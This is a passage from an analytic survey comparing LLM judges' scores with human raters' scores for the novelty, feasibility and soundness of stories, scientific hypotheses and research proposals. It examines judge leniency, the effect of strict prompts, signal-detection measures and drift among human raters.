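RQ-Bench shows a reversal but doesn't give a signed gap between judge and human scores. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) reports average judge and human scores for both human-written and machine-written stories, so we can compute the gap for each source. The study used 100 stories by users of a Reddit writing forum and 20 stories from each of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 volunteers, from professors to people outside academia, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11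 dimensions, with about two ratings per story. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored each dimension in a separate prompt. Neither the volunteers nor the judge were told who had written each story.

The table shows the judge's average minus the volunteers' average for the dimensions closest to novelty, and for overall creativity.

| Dimension | Gap, human-written | Gap, machine-written | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
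| Novelty | +1.17 | +1.72 | +0.55 |
| Originality | +1.55 | +1.82 | +0.27 |
| Surprise | +1.57 | +1.83 | +0.26 |
| Creativity | +1.74 | +1.73 | −0.01 |

The judge scores both human-written and machine-written stories higher than the human panel does on all 11 dimensions. On novelty, it scores human-written stories 1.17 points higher than this panel does, which we take as its general shift (b). The gap is 0.55 points larger for machine-written stories (d). About two thirds of the gap on machine-written stories would therefore exist regardless of who wrote them. The extra 0.55 is roughly three standard errors from zero if we treat the four averages as independent.

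Tutone and colleagues emphasise the judge's preference for machine-written stories, which they call self-preference. But none of the five generators was a Llama model like the judge, so the data show a preference for machine-written text in general. The volunteers scored the two sources nearly the same for novelty, 3.03 and 3.18.

The 5-point ceiling distorts the last column. The judge gave every machine-written story 5 out of 5 for effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, originality, value and creativity. Human-written stories averaged 4.90 for creativity, so the judge could score machine-written stories at most 0.10 points higher. On creativity alone, the judge therefore appears equally lenient with both sources. Novelty left more room because human-written stories averaged 4.20, but machine-written stories still came close to the ceiling at 4.90. The true source-dependent shift may therefore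 be larger than 0.55.

The volunteers' scale ran from "poor" to "excellent", while the judge's prompt reserved 5 for "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence for the aspect". A story can show clear evidence of a new idea without deserving "excellent" for novelty, so the prompt's wording may have raised the judge's scores. Because the instructions were the same for both sources, this would mostly inflate b.

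The other feature is translation. Native Italian speakers made up 91% of the volunteers, and every story was available in English and Italian. Gemini 3 Pro translated the human-written stories, so many volunteers may have read them in the model's wording. This could have hidden stylistic differences between the two sources and brought the volunteers' scores for them closer together, which would affect d.

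Subtracting the average gap from the judge's scores would not make them match the volunteers' scores. Among the human-written stories, the judge's novelty scores had no statistically significant rank correlation with the volunteers', and for surprise the correlation was 0.01. The judge also seems to have scored creativity by different criteria. Its creativity scores correlated most strongly with its scores for elaboration (richness of detail) and not at all with its scores for surprise, while the volunteers' creativity scores were more closely tied to novelty, originality and surprise.

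Tutone and colleagues also measured each story's perplexity, which is high when its words are hard for a language model to predict. The judge gave higher novelty scores to stories with lower perplexity, as measured by the judge model itself. This could explain the judge's bonus for machine-written text, because language models tend to write predictable text. But the correlation could also come from mixing human-written and machine-written stories. Among the machine-written stories alone, with perplexity measured by a smaller Llama model, the correlation was very weak and had the opposite sign.

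### Scientific hypotheses on a nine-point scale

In the survey by Bao and colleagues, 26 language models generated hypotheses from the background and open puzzle of each scientist's paper. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave 25,139 usable evaluations, scoring novelty, feasibility and the probability of being true from 1 to 9. Three LLM judges used the same rubric: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, an OpenAI system that searches the web before answering.

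The judges' scores, which Bao and colleagues at one point describe as near-identical "ratings of mediocrity", clustered in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists' averages lay near the middle in every field. So the average gap is probably positive despite that description, though smaller relative to the scale than the one for short stories.

The difference in spread was more striking, because the judges rarely gave the very low or very high scores that the scientists used routinely. As a result, the judges score furthest above the scientists on the hypotheses that scientists score low, and below them on the ones they score highest. Telling the judges to use the extreme scores when a hypothesis was clearly poor or excellent raised the standard deviation of their scores by only 0.33 points.

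The judges' scores also correlated weakly with the scientists', at most 0.35 on any dimension. The scientists were responding partly to information the judges didn't have. A scientist tended to rate a hypothesis as less novel, but more feasible and more probable, when it resembled the hypotheses in their own paper. An increase of 0.1 in embedding similarity was associated with a novelty score about 0.3 points lower. Giving the judge the scientist's own hypotheses as a perspective to adopt helped only slightly in most tests.

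The main survey can't separate b from d because the scientists rated only machine-generated hypotheses. In an additional test using the background and puzzle from each of 5,000 papers, Bao and colleagues had two of the judges score the scientists' own hypotheses as well.

| Judge | Novelty, scientists' hypotheses | Novelty, machine-generated | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6.20 | 7.30 | +1.11 |
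| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.36 | 6.67 | +2.31 |

Gemini's 4.36 is below the midpoint of the scale, so this judge did not score everything high. A bias intrinsic to the judge would, by itself, have raised both columns equally.

The difference between the columns could still be a real difference in novelty. The prompt asked the models to be creative, go beyond their existing knowledge and propose untested ideas. The scientists' hypotheses came from papers they had written, and they had to consider whether an idea was likely to work. In Si and colleagues' experiment, human expert reviewers also rated machine-generated research ideas as more novel than ideas by human researchers. To find out how much of the +1.11 or +2.31 is bias, independent scientists would have to rate both sets of hypotheses without knowing their source.

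In the same test, the judges scored the scientists' hypotheses only 2–4% higher than the machine-generated ones for feasibility and probability, a difference that was not statistically significant. So the judges' preference for machine-generated hypotheses was specific to novelty. The survey's definition of feasibility makes this less surprising. A hypothesis earned a 9 if it stated clear relationships between measurable variables and the rater could readily imagine an experiment, and a language model can meet that standard mostly by writing precisely.

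As with novelty, the judges' separate scores were a poor guide to which hypothesis a scientist considered more feasible. They matched the scientists' choices in 36–41% of pairs, compared with 56–59% when the judges compared the two hypotheses directly.

### Research ideas and design sketches

Some validation studies find that a novelty judge agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) tests its novelty judge on 98 research ideas about language technology, half written by people and half by a language model, which experts had already scored from 1 to 10. The paper compares the mean absolute difference between the judge's scores and individual reviewers' scores with the mean absolute difference between reviewers.

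The mean absolute difference ignores direction, so a similar figure for both comparisons would not rule out a positive scoring bias. It would only limit its size, since the mean gap can't be larger than the mean absolute difference.

The paper acknowledges that its correlations may slightly favour the judge, because they compare the judge with the reviewers' combined score but compare reviewers with one another individually. Half of the 98 ideas come from people and half from a model, and all of them have human scores, so the same data could be used to calculate the signed gap between judge and human scores for each source. This would directly test whether the judge's shift depends on who produced the idea.

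Design sketches are the clearest case of an LLM judge scoring novelty lower than human raters do. In Edwards and colleagues' study of milk frother sketches, the o3 judge scored uniqueness lower than the human raters did but creativity higher, so the gap between judge and human scores for creativity is a poor substitute for the gap for novelty.

The sketch judge's prompt included rated examples, and any low scores among them may have indicated that experts use the bottom of the scale. The story judge had only a written definition and a description of the scale. But the studies also differ in the kind of output, the judge model and the raters, so this comparison can't establish that the examples caused the negative gap.

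The sign of the gap thus varies with the output and the scale:

| Output and scale | Judge–human gap on novelty |
| --- | --- |
| Short stories, 1–5 | Positive for both sources, and larger for machine-written stories |
| Machine-generated hypotheses, 1–9 | Probably positive on average, large for those that scientists score low, and negative for those they score highest |
| Research questions, pairwise choice | No signed gap, but judges favour GPT-5.5's questions where experts favour the references |
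| Research ideas, 1–10 | Sign unknown, because a mean absolute difference has no direction |
| Milk frother sketches, 1–6 | Negative for uniqueness |

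## How far above human raters do LLM judges score feasibility?

In the few studies where people and LLM judges both scored whether an idea could be carried out, the judges' scores were about the same as the human scores or lower. But LLM judges approve far more badly designed research plans than experts do. These findings differ partly because "feasibility" covers several different questions.

A plan to test whether a new training method makes translation software more accurate is feasible if someone could carry it out with the available time, money and equipment. It is sound if the experiment could show whether the hypothesis is true. If the new method gets twice as much training data as the old one, the plan may still be feasible, but it isn't sound, because a better result might come from the extra data. The plan succeeds if the new method works, and many feasible, sound plans fail.

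Scientists answer at least some of these questions differently. In Bao and colleagues' survey, scientists rated hypotheses separately for feasibility, which there meant testability, and for probability of being true. The researchers then trained models on these ratings to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist rated higher. Models trained only on the probability ratings picked the hypothesis rated more feasible in 41–51% of test pairs, depending on the field, which is no better than guessing. Models trained on the feasibility ratings did so in 57–65%. A judge's leniency on one of these questions is therefore weak evidence that it is lenient on another.

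### Research proposals without their results

The largest test concerns soundness. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned papers submitted to the ICLR conference between 2022 and 2026 back into research proposals. From 35,209 submissions, they kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and nearly agreed about soundness. They classed the 641 papers with an average soundness score of at least 3 out of 4 as strong proposals and the 458 with 2 or less as weak ones, and dropped those in between.

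Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments from each paper, staying close to the original wording and leaving out the results. To catch invented content, the researchers split each extract into single claims and had another model check each one against the paper. They kept an extract if the paper supported at least 70% of its claims.

Twelve models then wrote a justification for each proposal and classified its scientific rigor as "low" or "high". On average, they rated 91.8% of the strong proposals and 74.0% of the weak ones "high". Llama 3.3 70B rated 98.0% of the weak ones "high".

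The reviewers had seen the results and the models hadn't, which could make the comparison unfair. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals, one expert per proposal, from the hypothesis and plan alone. Against these labels, the models passed 64.8% of the weak proposals and 91.1% of the strong ones. Little of the drop from 74.0% to 64.8% comes from the new labels, because the models also passed only 65.3% of the weak proposals when the same 327 were scored against the reviewers' labels.

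We calculated from the reported percentages that the experts rejected 191 of the 208 proposals that the reviewers' scores marked as weak, and accepted 69 of the 119 marked as strong. Their agreement with the reviewers averaged 75% across the two groups, against 59% for the models. So the proposals contained enough information for people to recover much of the reviewers' verdict, and the missing results can't be the main reason the models passed so many weak plans.

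All these ideas came from papers submitted to a conference, so the leniency is unlikely to be a reaction to machine-generated ideas. It could still be partly a reaction to Gemini's wording, though the extracts stay close to the papers. *SoundnessBench* is therefore some of the better evidence that the bias comes from the judge itself, at least on soundness. It has no machine-generated proposals for comparison, so it can't show whether judges would be even more lenient toward those.

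### What the strict prompt changed

Ho and colleagues also tried a strict prompt, which told the models to answer "low" unless the plan was clearly rigorous. The models then passed only 19.9% of the weak proposals, but also only 36.2% of the strong ones. Balanced accuracy went from 58.9% to 58.2%. This measure averages the share of weak proposals rejected and the share of strong proposals passed, so random guessing would score 50%.

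To see what happened, suppose a judge gives each proposal a rough internal score and passes everything above a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the judge passes too many weak proposals, and raising it helps. But if the scores of weak and strong proposals overlap heavily, every threshold produces many errors of one kind or the other. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgments, measures the two problems separately:

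```
discrimination = z(strong passed) − z(weak passed)
threshold      = −[z(strong passed) + z(weak passed)] / 2
```

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discrimination is the distance between the judge's average internal scores for weak and strong proposals, in standard deviations of those scores. A threshold of 0 is midway between the two averages, and a negative threshold is lenient. The last three columns below are calculated from the reported pass rates.

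| Model and prompt | Strong passed | Weak passed | Balanced accuracy | Discrimination | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 12, standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 58.9% | 0.75 | −1.02 |
| Average of 12, strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 58.2% | 0.49 | +0.60 |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 74.6% | 35.4% | 69.6% | 1.04 | −0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 97.2% | 71.8% | 62.7% | 1.33 | −1.24 |
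| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 66.4% | 27.8% | 69.3% | 1.01 | +0.08 |

The strict prompt moved the average threshold by 1.6 standard deviations, from very lenient to rather severe, and discrimination got slightly worse. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini rejected nearly everything under the strict prompt, so their discrimination can't be estimated. None of the other ten models improved in discrimination by more than 0.05.

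GPT-5.4 looks like an exception under the standard prompt, since it rejected 64.6% of the weak proposals when the average model rejected 26.0%. Most of its advantage over the other strong models seems to be a better-placed threshold. Under the strict prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar threshold and almost the same balanced accuracy. (The comparison of discrimination at very different thresholds relies on the bell curves having equal width, but this one doesn't, because the two thresholds are close together.)

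A stricter prompt can reduce a judge's errors if the judge was too lenient to begin with. The same stricter prompt raised Claude Opus 4.6's balanced accuracy by almost seven points but lowered GPT-5.4's by nearly twenty, because GPT-5.4's threshold was already near the middle.

### Memorised reviews, length and other explanations

ICLR papers and their reviews are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Remembering a harsh review should have helped a model reject the paper, but the models passed most of the weak proposals. Ho and colleagues also looked at the 2026 submissions alone, using models whose training data ended before September 2025. These models passed 77.5% of the weak proposals, compared with 73.9% on the full set. Masking method names and other identifying phrases changed the pass rates by about one percentage point.

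The control for surface features is less convincing. Ho and colleagues built simple rules that each classified proposals by a single count, such as length or number of experiments. The length rule passed 41.5% of the weak proposals and 63.3% of the strong ones, a balanced accuracy of 60.9%, slightly above the average LLM's. Because the rules mostly rejected too many proposals while the LLMs passed too many, they conclude that surface features alone don't explain the LLMs' behaviour. But the balance between these two errors depends on the threshold, which they set for each rule midway between the averages of the weak and strong groups. An LLM that relied on length but used a lenient threshold would also pass too many proposals.

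Human experts may also favor longer proposals. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared pairs of machine-generated proposals. When the systems that wrote them had similar ratings, the experts preferred the longer proposal in 52.8–58.7% of comparisons, depending on the criterion.

Better evidence that a model responds to content comes from a test in which Ho and colleagues deliberately damaged 100 strong proposals. They replaced the datasets and evaluation metrics with ones from a different field, so that the experiments no longer fitted the hypothesis. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. A judge that based its verdicts only on length and structure would have kept approving these proposals, though the test covered only this model and this rather crude kind of flaw.

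In the Qwen3.5 family, the larger model was more lenient but also better at telling strong proposals from weak ones. The 2-billion-parameter model hardly distinguished them, passing 71.8% of strong proposals and 69.0% of weak ones. The 35-billion-parameter model passed 92.8% of strong proposals and 80.8% of weak ones.

At least in the Qwen family, the leniency was present before instruction tuning, the later stage of training that makes a model follow requests and may make it agreeable. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen model passed 81.0% of the weak proposals before this stage and 80.8% after it.

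Access to the literature didn't solve the problem either. ScholarEval, a system that searches for earlier papers on each proposed method before scoring its soundness from 0 to 10, passed every proposal when the researchers set the pass mark at 5 or 6. With a pass mark of 8, it passed 65.7% of the weak proposals and 73.3% of the strong ones among the 396 for which it found enough literature. Ho and colleagues count this as a modest improvement, and it is more even-handed than either prompt. But its balanced accuracy was only 53.8%, compared with 52.9% for the standard prompt and 58.0% for the strict prompt on the same proposals, and here too the results depended mostly on the pass mark.

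The leniency was also spread across the collection. The pass rate for weak proposals was between 67% and 80% in every year, and above 70% for both badly written and well-written papers. It varied more by subject, from 50% in neuroscience and cognitive science to 89% in applications to vision, audio and language.

Label errors could explain the strict prompt's false rejections if the models had caught flaws that the reviewers missed. To test this, Ho and colleagues looked only at strong papers that the conference had also selected for a talk or other distinction. The models still rejected 61.3% of these, compared with 63.8% of all strong proposals.

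The justifications suggest that the models sometimes identify a flaw but give it little weight. One weak proposal claimed to offer an efficient method for processing speech but listed no measure of speed or compute use. GPT-5.4 called this omission important and still answered "high". Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the plan might already include the measurements implicitly. A few examples can't show how common this is, but they are more consistent with a lenient threshold than with an inability to detect flaws.

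Newer judges may do better. The twelve models in *SoundnessBench* are all older than the strongest models of late 2026. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and a GPT-6 Astra judge scored 72 machine-generated research ideas on six qualities. The judge's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59 on average, and the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. The judge agreed with the experts as much as they agreed with one another on every quality except soundness, where the experts also agreed least. These correlations don't show whether GPT-6 Astra still passes too many weak plans.

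### From pass rates to a gap in scores

The 74.0% error rate shows leniency only when compared with the error rate on strong proposals, of which the *SoundnessBench* models rejected only 8.2%. A judge that tossed a coin would pass half of the weak proposals without being lenient, because it would also reject half of the strong ones.

Under the standard prompt, the models passed about 84% of all 1,099 proposals, while 58% counted as strong by the reviewers' scores, a gap of 26 percentage points. On the 327 proposals with expert verdicts, the models passed about 72% and the experts 26%, a gap of roughly 45 points. Under the strict prompt, the models' approval rate fell below the reviewers' by about 29 points and below the experts' by about 7.

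These gaps depend on the mix of proposals. If every proposal had been strong, the standard prompt would have produced a negative gap, because the models would have rejected 8% of them. The mix in *SoundnessBench* is artificial, since Ho and colleagues removed the proposals in the middle of the range.

We also can't convert the gaps into points on a scale, because the same gap in points can produce very different pass rates. A judge that adds 0.2 points to every score will pass all the weak proposals if they lie just below the pass mark, but none if they lie far below it. In *SoundnessBench*, reviewers gave the weak proposals an average score of 1.77 and the strong ones 3.22, so the weak ones were not borderline. A judge that added a constant to the reviewers' scores and passed everything above 2.5 would have to add about 0.7 to pass an average weak proposal. But noise in the judge's scores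 would also push some weak proposals over the pass mark, and nobody knows where the models set it.

The wording of the prompt makes the last problem worse. It describes a "low" proposal as one with a vague or trivial hypothesis, missing controls, weak metrics or fundamental flaws. A model could judge that a plan deserves 2 out of 4, as a reviewer did, and still answer "high" because it finds nothing fundamentally wrong. In one justification, GPT-5.4 listed several weaknesses and then wrote that, given the forced choice, the plan was closer to "high". Some of the apparent leniency may therefore come from the model and the reviewer using different standards for a pass. The experts chose between "sound" and "unsound", so their task doesn't settle this.

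ScholarEval gave about 97% of the weak proposals 7 or more out of 10. That looks generous for papers whose reviewers gave them less than half marks, but no human used ScholarEval's scale, so the size of the gap is unknown.

### Feasibility scores from people and judges

Studies in which both humans and LLMs score feasibility itself are much smaller. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Solution Ideas*, Mas'udah, Livotov and Nugroho had GPT-4o generate 50 ideas for cleaner, cheaper nickel recovery by froth flotation, which uses chemicals and air bubbles to separate minerals. GPT-4o and two experts, one in process engineering and one in database systems, then scored each idea from 0 to 2. Feasibility had three parts: whether the technology and resources exist, whether the cost is reasonable for the benefit, and whether the solution would work at large scale.

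GPT-4o's average feasibility score closely matched the experts', but its average novelty score was clearly higher than theirs. On individual ideas, it also agreed with the first expert more about feasibility than about novelty. Cohen's kappa was 0.39 to 0.52 for the three parts of feasibility and 0.02 to 0.24 for the parts of novelty.

The same judge and the same experts rated the same ideas for both novelty and feasibility. If GPT-4o were equally lenient on every question, or gave its own ideas a general bonus, its feasibility scores should have been too high as well, so something more specific raised its novelty scores.

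The three-point scale limits how large a gap can appear, though. For an idea about biodegradable chemicals, GPT-4o gave the maximum on all three parts of feasibility, while the experts averaged 1.33 and 1.00. For a proposal to run the flotation in several stages, it again gave the maximum, while the experts averaged 2.00 and 1.67. If the experts' scores were often near 2, the scale would have hidden most of any leniency.

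In *HypER* (2025), a study of a system that generates scientific hypotheses from chains of earlier papers, experts scored the hypotheses higher than the LLM judge did, particularly on feasibility and clarity. The study suggests that LLMs may favour fluent text over scientific plausibility. That could explain why the judge and the experts disagreed about which hypotheses were feasible, but by itself it would raise the judge's scores, so it doesn't explain why they were lower than the experts'.

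The rank correlation between the LLM judge and human raters on feasibility was −0.08, but with only 15 examples, the true value could plausibly be between about −0.6 and 0.5, so it is uncertain whether they disagree on the ranking.

A judge can also underrate the feasibility of one method's ideas relative to another's. *Debate as Reward* (2026) trains an idea generator using feedback from several LLMs that debate each idea. In pairwise comparisons by an LLM judge, this generator's ideas did worse on feasibility than those of several other generators. But experts who scored anonymised ideas for 30 open research questions from PhD candidates gave it the highest average feasibility score, 3.29 out of 5. The others averaged between 2.55 and 3.17.

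The study attributes the judge's preference to a trade-off between novelty and feasibility, which it describes as especially clear when an LLM evaluates the ideas. A judge that treats unusual ideas as impractical would penalise a generator that produces many of them, which would be a negative source-dependent bias. The evidence for this bias is thin, because experts scored the new generator only 0.12 points above the next best.

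Product design studies often score feasibility only as part of usefulness. Zhang, Han and Ahmed-Kristensen (2025), in *Exploring the use of LLMs to evaluate design creativity*, had ten LLMs and two design experts score 78 ideas for holding hot drinks, 37 from people and 41 from ChatGPT. To score usefulness, the models answered four yes-or-no questions: whether the product solves the problem, whether it does so more efficiently than similar products, whether it is technically feasible, and whether it is easier to use or cheaper to maintain. A table of rules then converted the answers into a score from 0 to 6.

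They counted a model as aligned with the experts if both scores fell into the same one of four bands. The procedure increased alignment for most models compared with a basic prompt, but the count doesn't show whether the remaining errors were too high or too low. A single usefulness score also doesn't separate how well a product works from whether anyone could build it. The o3 judge scored the milk frothers' usefulness higher than both experts did, but it could have been lenient about how well they work and accurate about whether anyone could build them.

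## Could the human raters be the ones who are off?

A strict human panel produces a gap between the judge's scores and the lower human scores, just as a lenient judge does. If an idea deserves 3.5 out of 5 for novelty and the judge gives it 4 while the panel gives it 3, each is off by half a point. The one-point gap would be the same if the panel were right and the judge were a full point too high.

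Human errors can also hide a judge's leniency. Raters who don't know the earlier work on a topic will mistake old ideas for new ones and give them high novelty scores. This shrinks the gap between the raters and the judge, so the same judge would look more lenient beside a better-informed panel. Consistent with this, the scientists in Bao and colleagues' study gave lower novelty scores to hypotheses that resembled their own. A lack of expertise could push feasibility scores either way, since an outsider may overlook a serious obstacle or mistake a routine step for one.

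How leniently people rate also depends on what the score is for. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which workers typed out text from 100 hard-to-read images and other people rated the workers from 0 to 100. Raters saw each worker's results on ten of the images, and the correct rating was the percentage of all 100 that the worker got right. When the rating determined the worker's bonus, raters gave 9.7 points more for the same results. GPT-5-mini received the same instructions, and the bonus made no difference to its ratings. Reviewers paid a flat fee to score anonymous research ideas have little reason to be lenient, though a panel scoring its colleagues' proposals might have more.

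Fatigue is harder to detect. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that most severity models assume a rater is equally strict from the first output to the last. If a panel grew harsher over a long session, such a model would give it a single intermediate severity.

### An idea scored twice

Giving raters the same output twice can show whether their standards have moved. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, did this with 63 researchers at Duke University, who gave 7,938 ratings in two rounds. In each round, a researcher rated six machine-generated ideas and one control idea from a published paper in their field. The control was the same both times, but the researchers didn't know that an idea would return. The rounds were a median of 23 days apart.

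In the notation used earlier, with b now depending on the round:

```
second score − first score = [b(r, round 2) − b(r, round 1)] + noise
```

Comparing a repeated control's scores cancels out the idea's quality, which hasn't changed, and any constant strictness in a rater. The comparison can therefore show that a panel has become more lenient, but not whether it was too strict to begin with.

The control's overall score rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general drift. Different ways of removing outliers gave rises between 0.31 and 0.48, only some of them statistically significant. Individual scores were much less stable than the average. One researcher's score would have had to change by about 4.4 points to be confidently distinguished from noise.

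The control's position in the survey didn't predict its score, so there was no sign of fatigue. But each survey contained only seven ideas and took 20 to 30 minutes.

Zhang and colleagues also used the control to check an apparent improvement. Between rounds, they tuned an LLM evaluator to the first round of human scores and used it to pick new ideas from the same pool. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but subtracting each researcher's change on the control brings the difference to −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

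They conclude that the gain disappeared, but the interval includes a gain of 0.4 points. Each researcher had only one control, and subtracting its score adds noise to the result. The correction is also valid only if the researchers' standards shifted equally for published and machine-generated ideas. If reading machine-generated ideas had made them appreciate a published idea more, the control's score would have risen even if they had not become more lenient overall.

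Rater drift can distort the judge–human gap when a team collects human scores at different times. Suppose a panel scores an old generator's ideas in spring and a new generator's in autumn, and becomes 0.44 points more lenient in between. The gap for the new generator will be 0.44 points smaller even if the judge treats both generators alike, so the judge will appear to have a source-dependent bias. Having the panel score a few of the same ideas in both rounds would reveal the drift.

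### Six experts and 22 ideas

Experts who score the same ideas at the same time also disagree. *Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced LiveIdeaBench, a benchmark in which models generate a scientific idea from a single keyword and LLM judges score it. To validate the judges, six experts scored 22 ideas about partial differential equations on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing which of 11 models had produced each idea.

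The experts agreed well on originality, with an intraclass correlation of 0.823, and poorly on feasibility, with 0.453. Those figures are for the average rating of all six experts. For a single expert's rating, they work out to about 0.44 for originality and 0.12 for feasibility.

The published ratings show that the experts disagreed by about as many points on originality as on feasibility, although the low figure for feasibility makes the human scores look too unreliable to compare with a judge's. The table breaks down the variance of the experts' scores and gives the LLM judges' averages, all calculated from those ratings.

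| | Originality | Feasibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance between ideas | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| Variance between experts' severities | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Leftover variance | 1.79 | 1.91 |
| LLM judges' average | 7.18 | 6.04 |
| Experts' average | 5.11 | 5.70 |
| Strictest and most lenient expert | 3.91 and 6.18 | 4.86 and 6.82 |
| Judge–human gap | +2.07 | +0.34 |

The big difference is in the first row. Most of the ideas proposed some combination of machine learning and conventional equation solvers, so they were about equally feasible, which lowers the intraclass correlation. (Ruan and colleagues describe their figures as absolute agreement, but the ratings reproduce them only with the consistency formula. Absolute agreement is 0.77 for originality and 0.40 for feasibility.)

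Disagreement of this kind makes the estimated gap noisier without pushing it up or down. An expert's score differs from what experts in general would give, partly because this expert is strict or lenient and partly for reasons specific to the idea. If the choice of experts favours neither strict nor lenient ones, these differences average out to zero over many possible panels. Any one panel may still be off. With k experts who all score the same n ideas, the variance of the panel's average around the average of all such experts is:

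```
V(experts) / k + V(leftover) / (n × k)
```

For originality, the first term is 0.75/6, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.35 points. The second is 1.79/132, which corresponds to 0.12 points. Adding ideas shrinks only the second term, so even a thousand ideas would leave the 0.35-point error from having only six experts.

Allowing for both terms, the 95% interval for the gap on these 22 ideas is roughly 1.1 to 3.0 for originality and −0.5 to 1.2 for feasibility. All six experts scored originality lower than the judges did. On feasibility, three experts averaged above the judges and three below, so another panel could easily have reversed the sign. The same experts answered both questions, so general strictness can't explain why the gap is so much larger for originality. They could still have been strict about originality in particular, perhaps because they had seen many proposals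 of this kind. Language models wrote all 22 ideas, so part of the gap may also come from the judges favoring machine-written text.

Two of the ideas happened to serve as a repeated control within the session because they came from the same model, began with the same two sentences and proposed the same method. One expert gave them 3 and 7 for originality, and another gave them 1 and 7 for clarity. Even averaged over six experts, the originality scores differed by 1.7 points, while the LLM judges' averages were 7.4 and 7.3. The judges were more consistent here, but consistent scores can all be too high. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) notes that people can also agree closely on a biased assessment.

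### Experts with their own standards

Disagreement among raters biases a panel's scores when strict or lenient raters are over-represented, which can easily happen on a panel of two or three people. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, collected about 3,100 expert scores for 307 product ideas that LLM systems had generated from patents. Some experts were much stricter on average than others, especially about user need and market size, though part of this difference may be due to which ideas each expert rated.

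Agreement on individual scores was also low. Krippendorff's alpha for technical validity was −0.03 among the language technology experts and −0.28 among the materials chemistry experts, no better than chance. For innovativeness, it was 0.33 and 0.46. So these experts, too, agreed more on novelty than on feasibility.

To test whether the experts disagreed systematically, Hirota and colleagues gave LLM judges examples of past scores and asked them to predict a particular expert's score for a new idea. On most dimensions, the judges predicted better with examples from the same expert than from other experts. If the experts had differed only by random noise, it wouldn't have mattered whose examples the judges saw. The judges may have learned little more than how strict each expert was, but a difference in strictness is still systematic.

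The study also reports that experts agree more on which ideas are above their own median, but its measure of this agreement isn't corrected for chance. It divides the number of ideas both experts picked by the number at least one of them picked. Two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would score about 0.33, even though their alpha would be about zero.

Missing ratings in the study could also distort a judge–human gap. Experts skipped the question about innovativeness if an idea seemed too vague or technically invalid, so the human average for innovativeness covers only the ideas that passed this screening. A fair comparison would use only the judge's scores for those ideas.

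Statistical models can correct for differences in strictness within a panel. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses the Rasch model to adjust for raters' strictness and for centrality, the habit of staying near the middle of the scale. The adjustment helps most when different people rate different outputs, because one method's ideas may get stricter raters by chance. But the model measures each rater's strictness relative to the other raters, so it can't show whether the whole panel is too strict.

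### What could arbitrate?

Deciding whether the judge or the human panel is off requires evidence other than their scores. The image-typing experiment had a correct answer, and GPT-5-mini's ratings were on average 8.9 points closer to it than the human ratings when no bonus was at stake, and 12.6 points closer when one was. Without a bonus, the human raters were about right on average (their fitted rating was about 42.6 at the average result of 42.5% correct), so their errors were mostly noise. With the bonus, they were also biased. If we had treated the human ratings as the standard there, we would have concluded that the model was too harsh.

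Where there is no correct answer, a judge may share the panel's bias. When Rilke and Sliwka asked GPT-5-mini to sort the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies into fifths by performance, it put only 0.2% in the bottom fifth. Managers who rate employees also rarely use the lowest grades, and Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned this pattern from human writing. Leniency that the judge and the panel share doesn't affect the gap between their scores, so a gap of zero doesn't show that either is right.

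A literature search can sometimes settle whether the LLM judge or the human raters are right about novelty. An earlier paper with the same idea shows that a high score is wrong, though failing to find one doesn't prove that the idea is new. The best evidence about feasibility and expected results comes from carrying out the idea.

### Research ideas before and after the work

In Si and colleagues' 2024 experiment, expert reviewers who didn't know where an idea came from scored machine-generated ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas. The topics all concerned new ways of prompting language models. The machine-generated ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It retrieved papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

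The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the machine-generated ones. Ideas were assigned at random within each researcher's preferred topics, and researchers could change experimental details but not the core method. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing the source of each idea. These are the average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

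| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Machine-generated, before | Machine-generated, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

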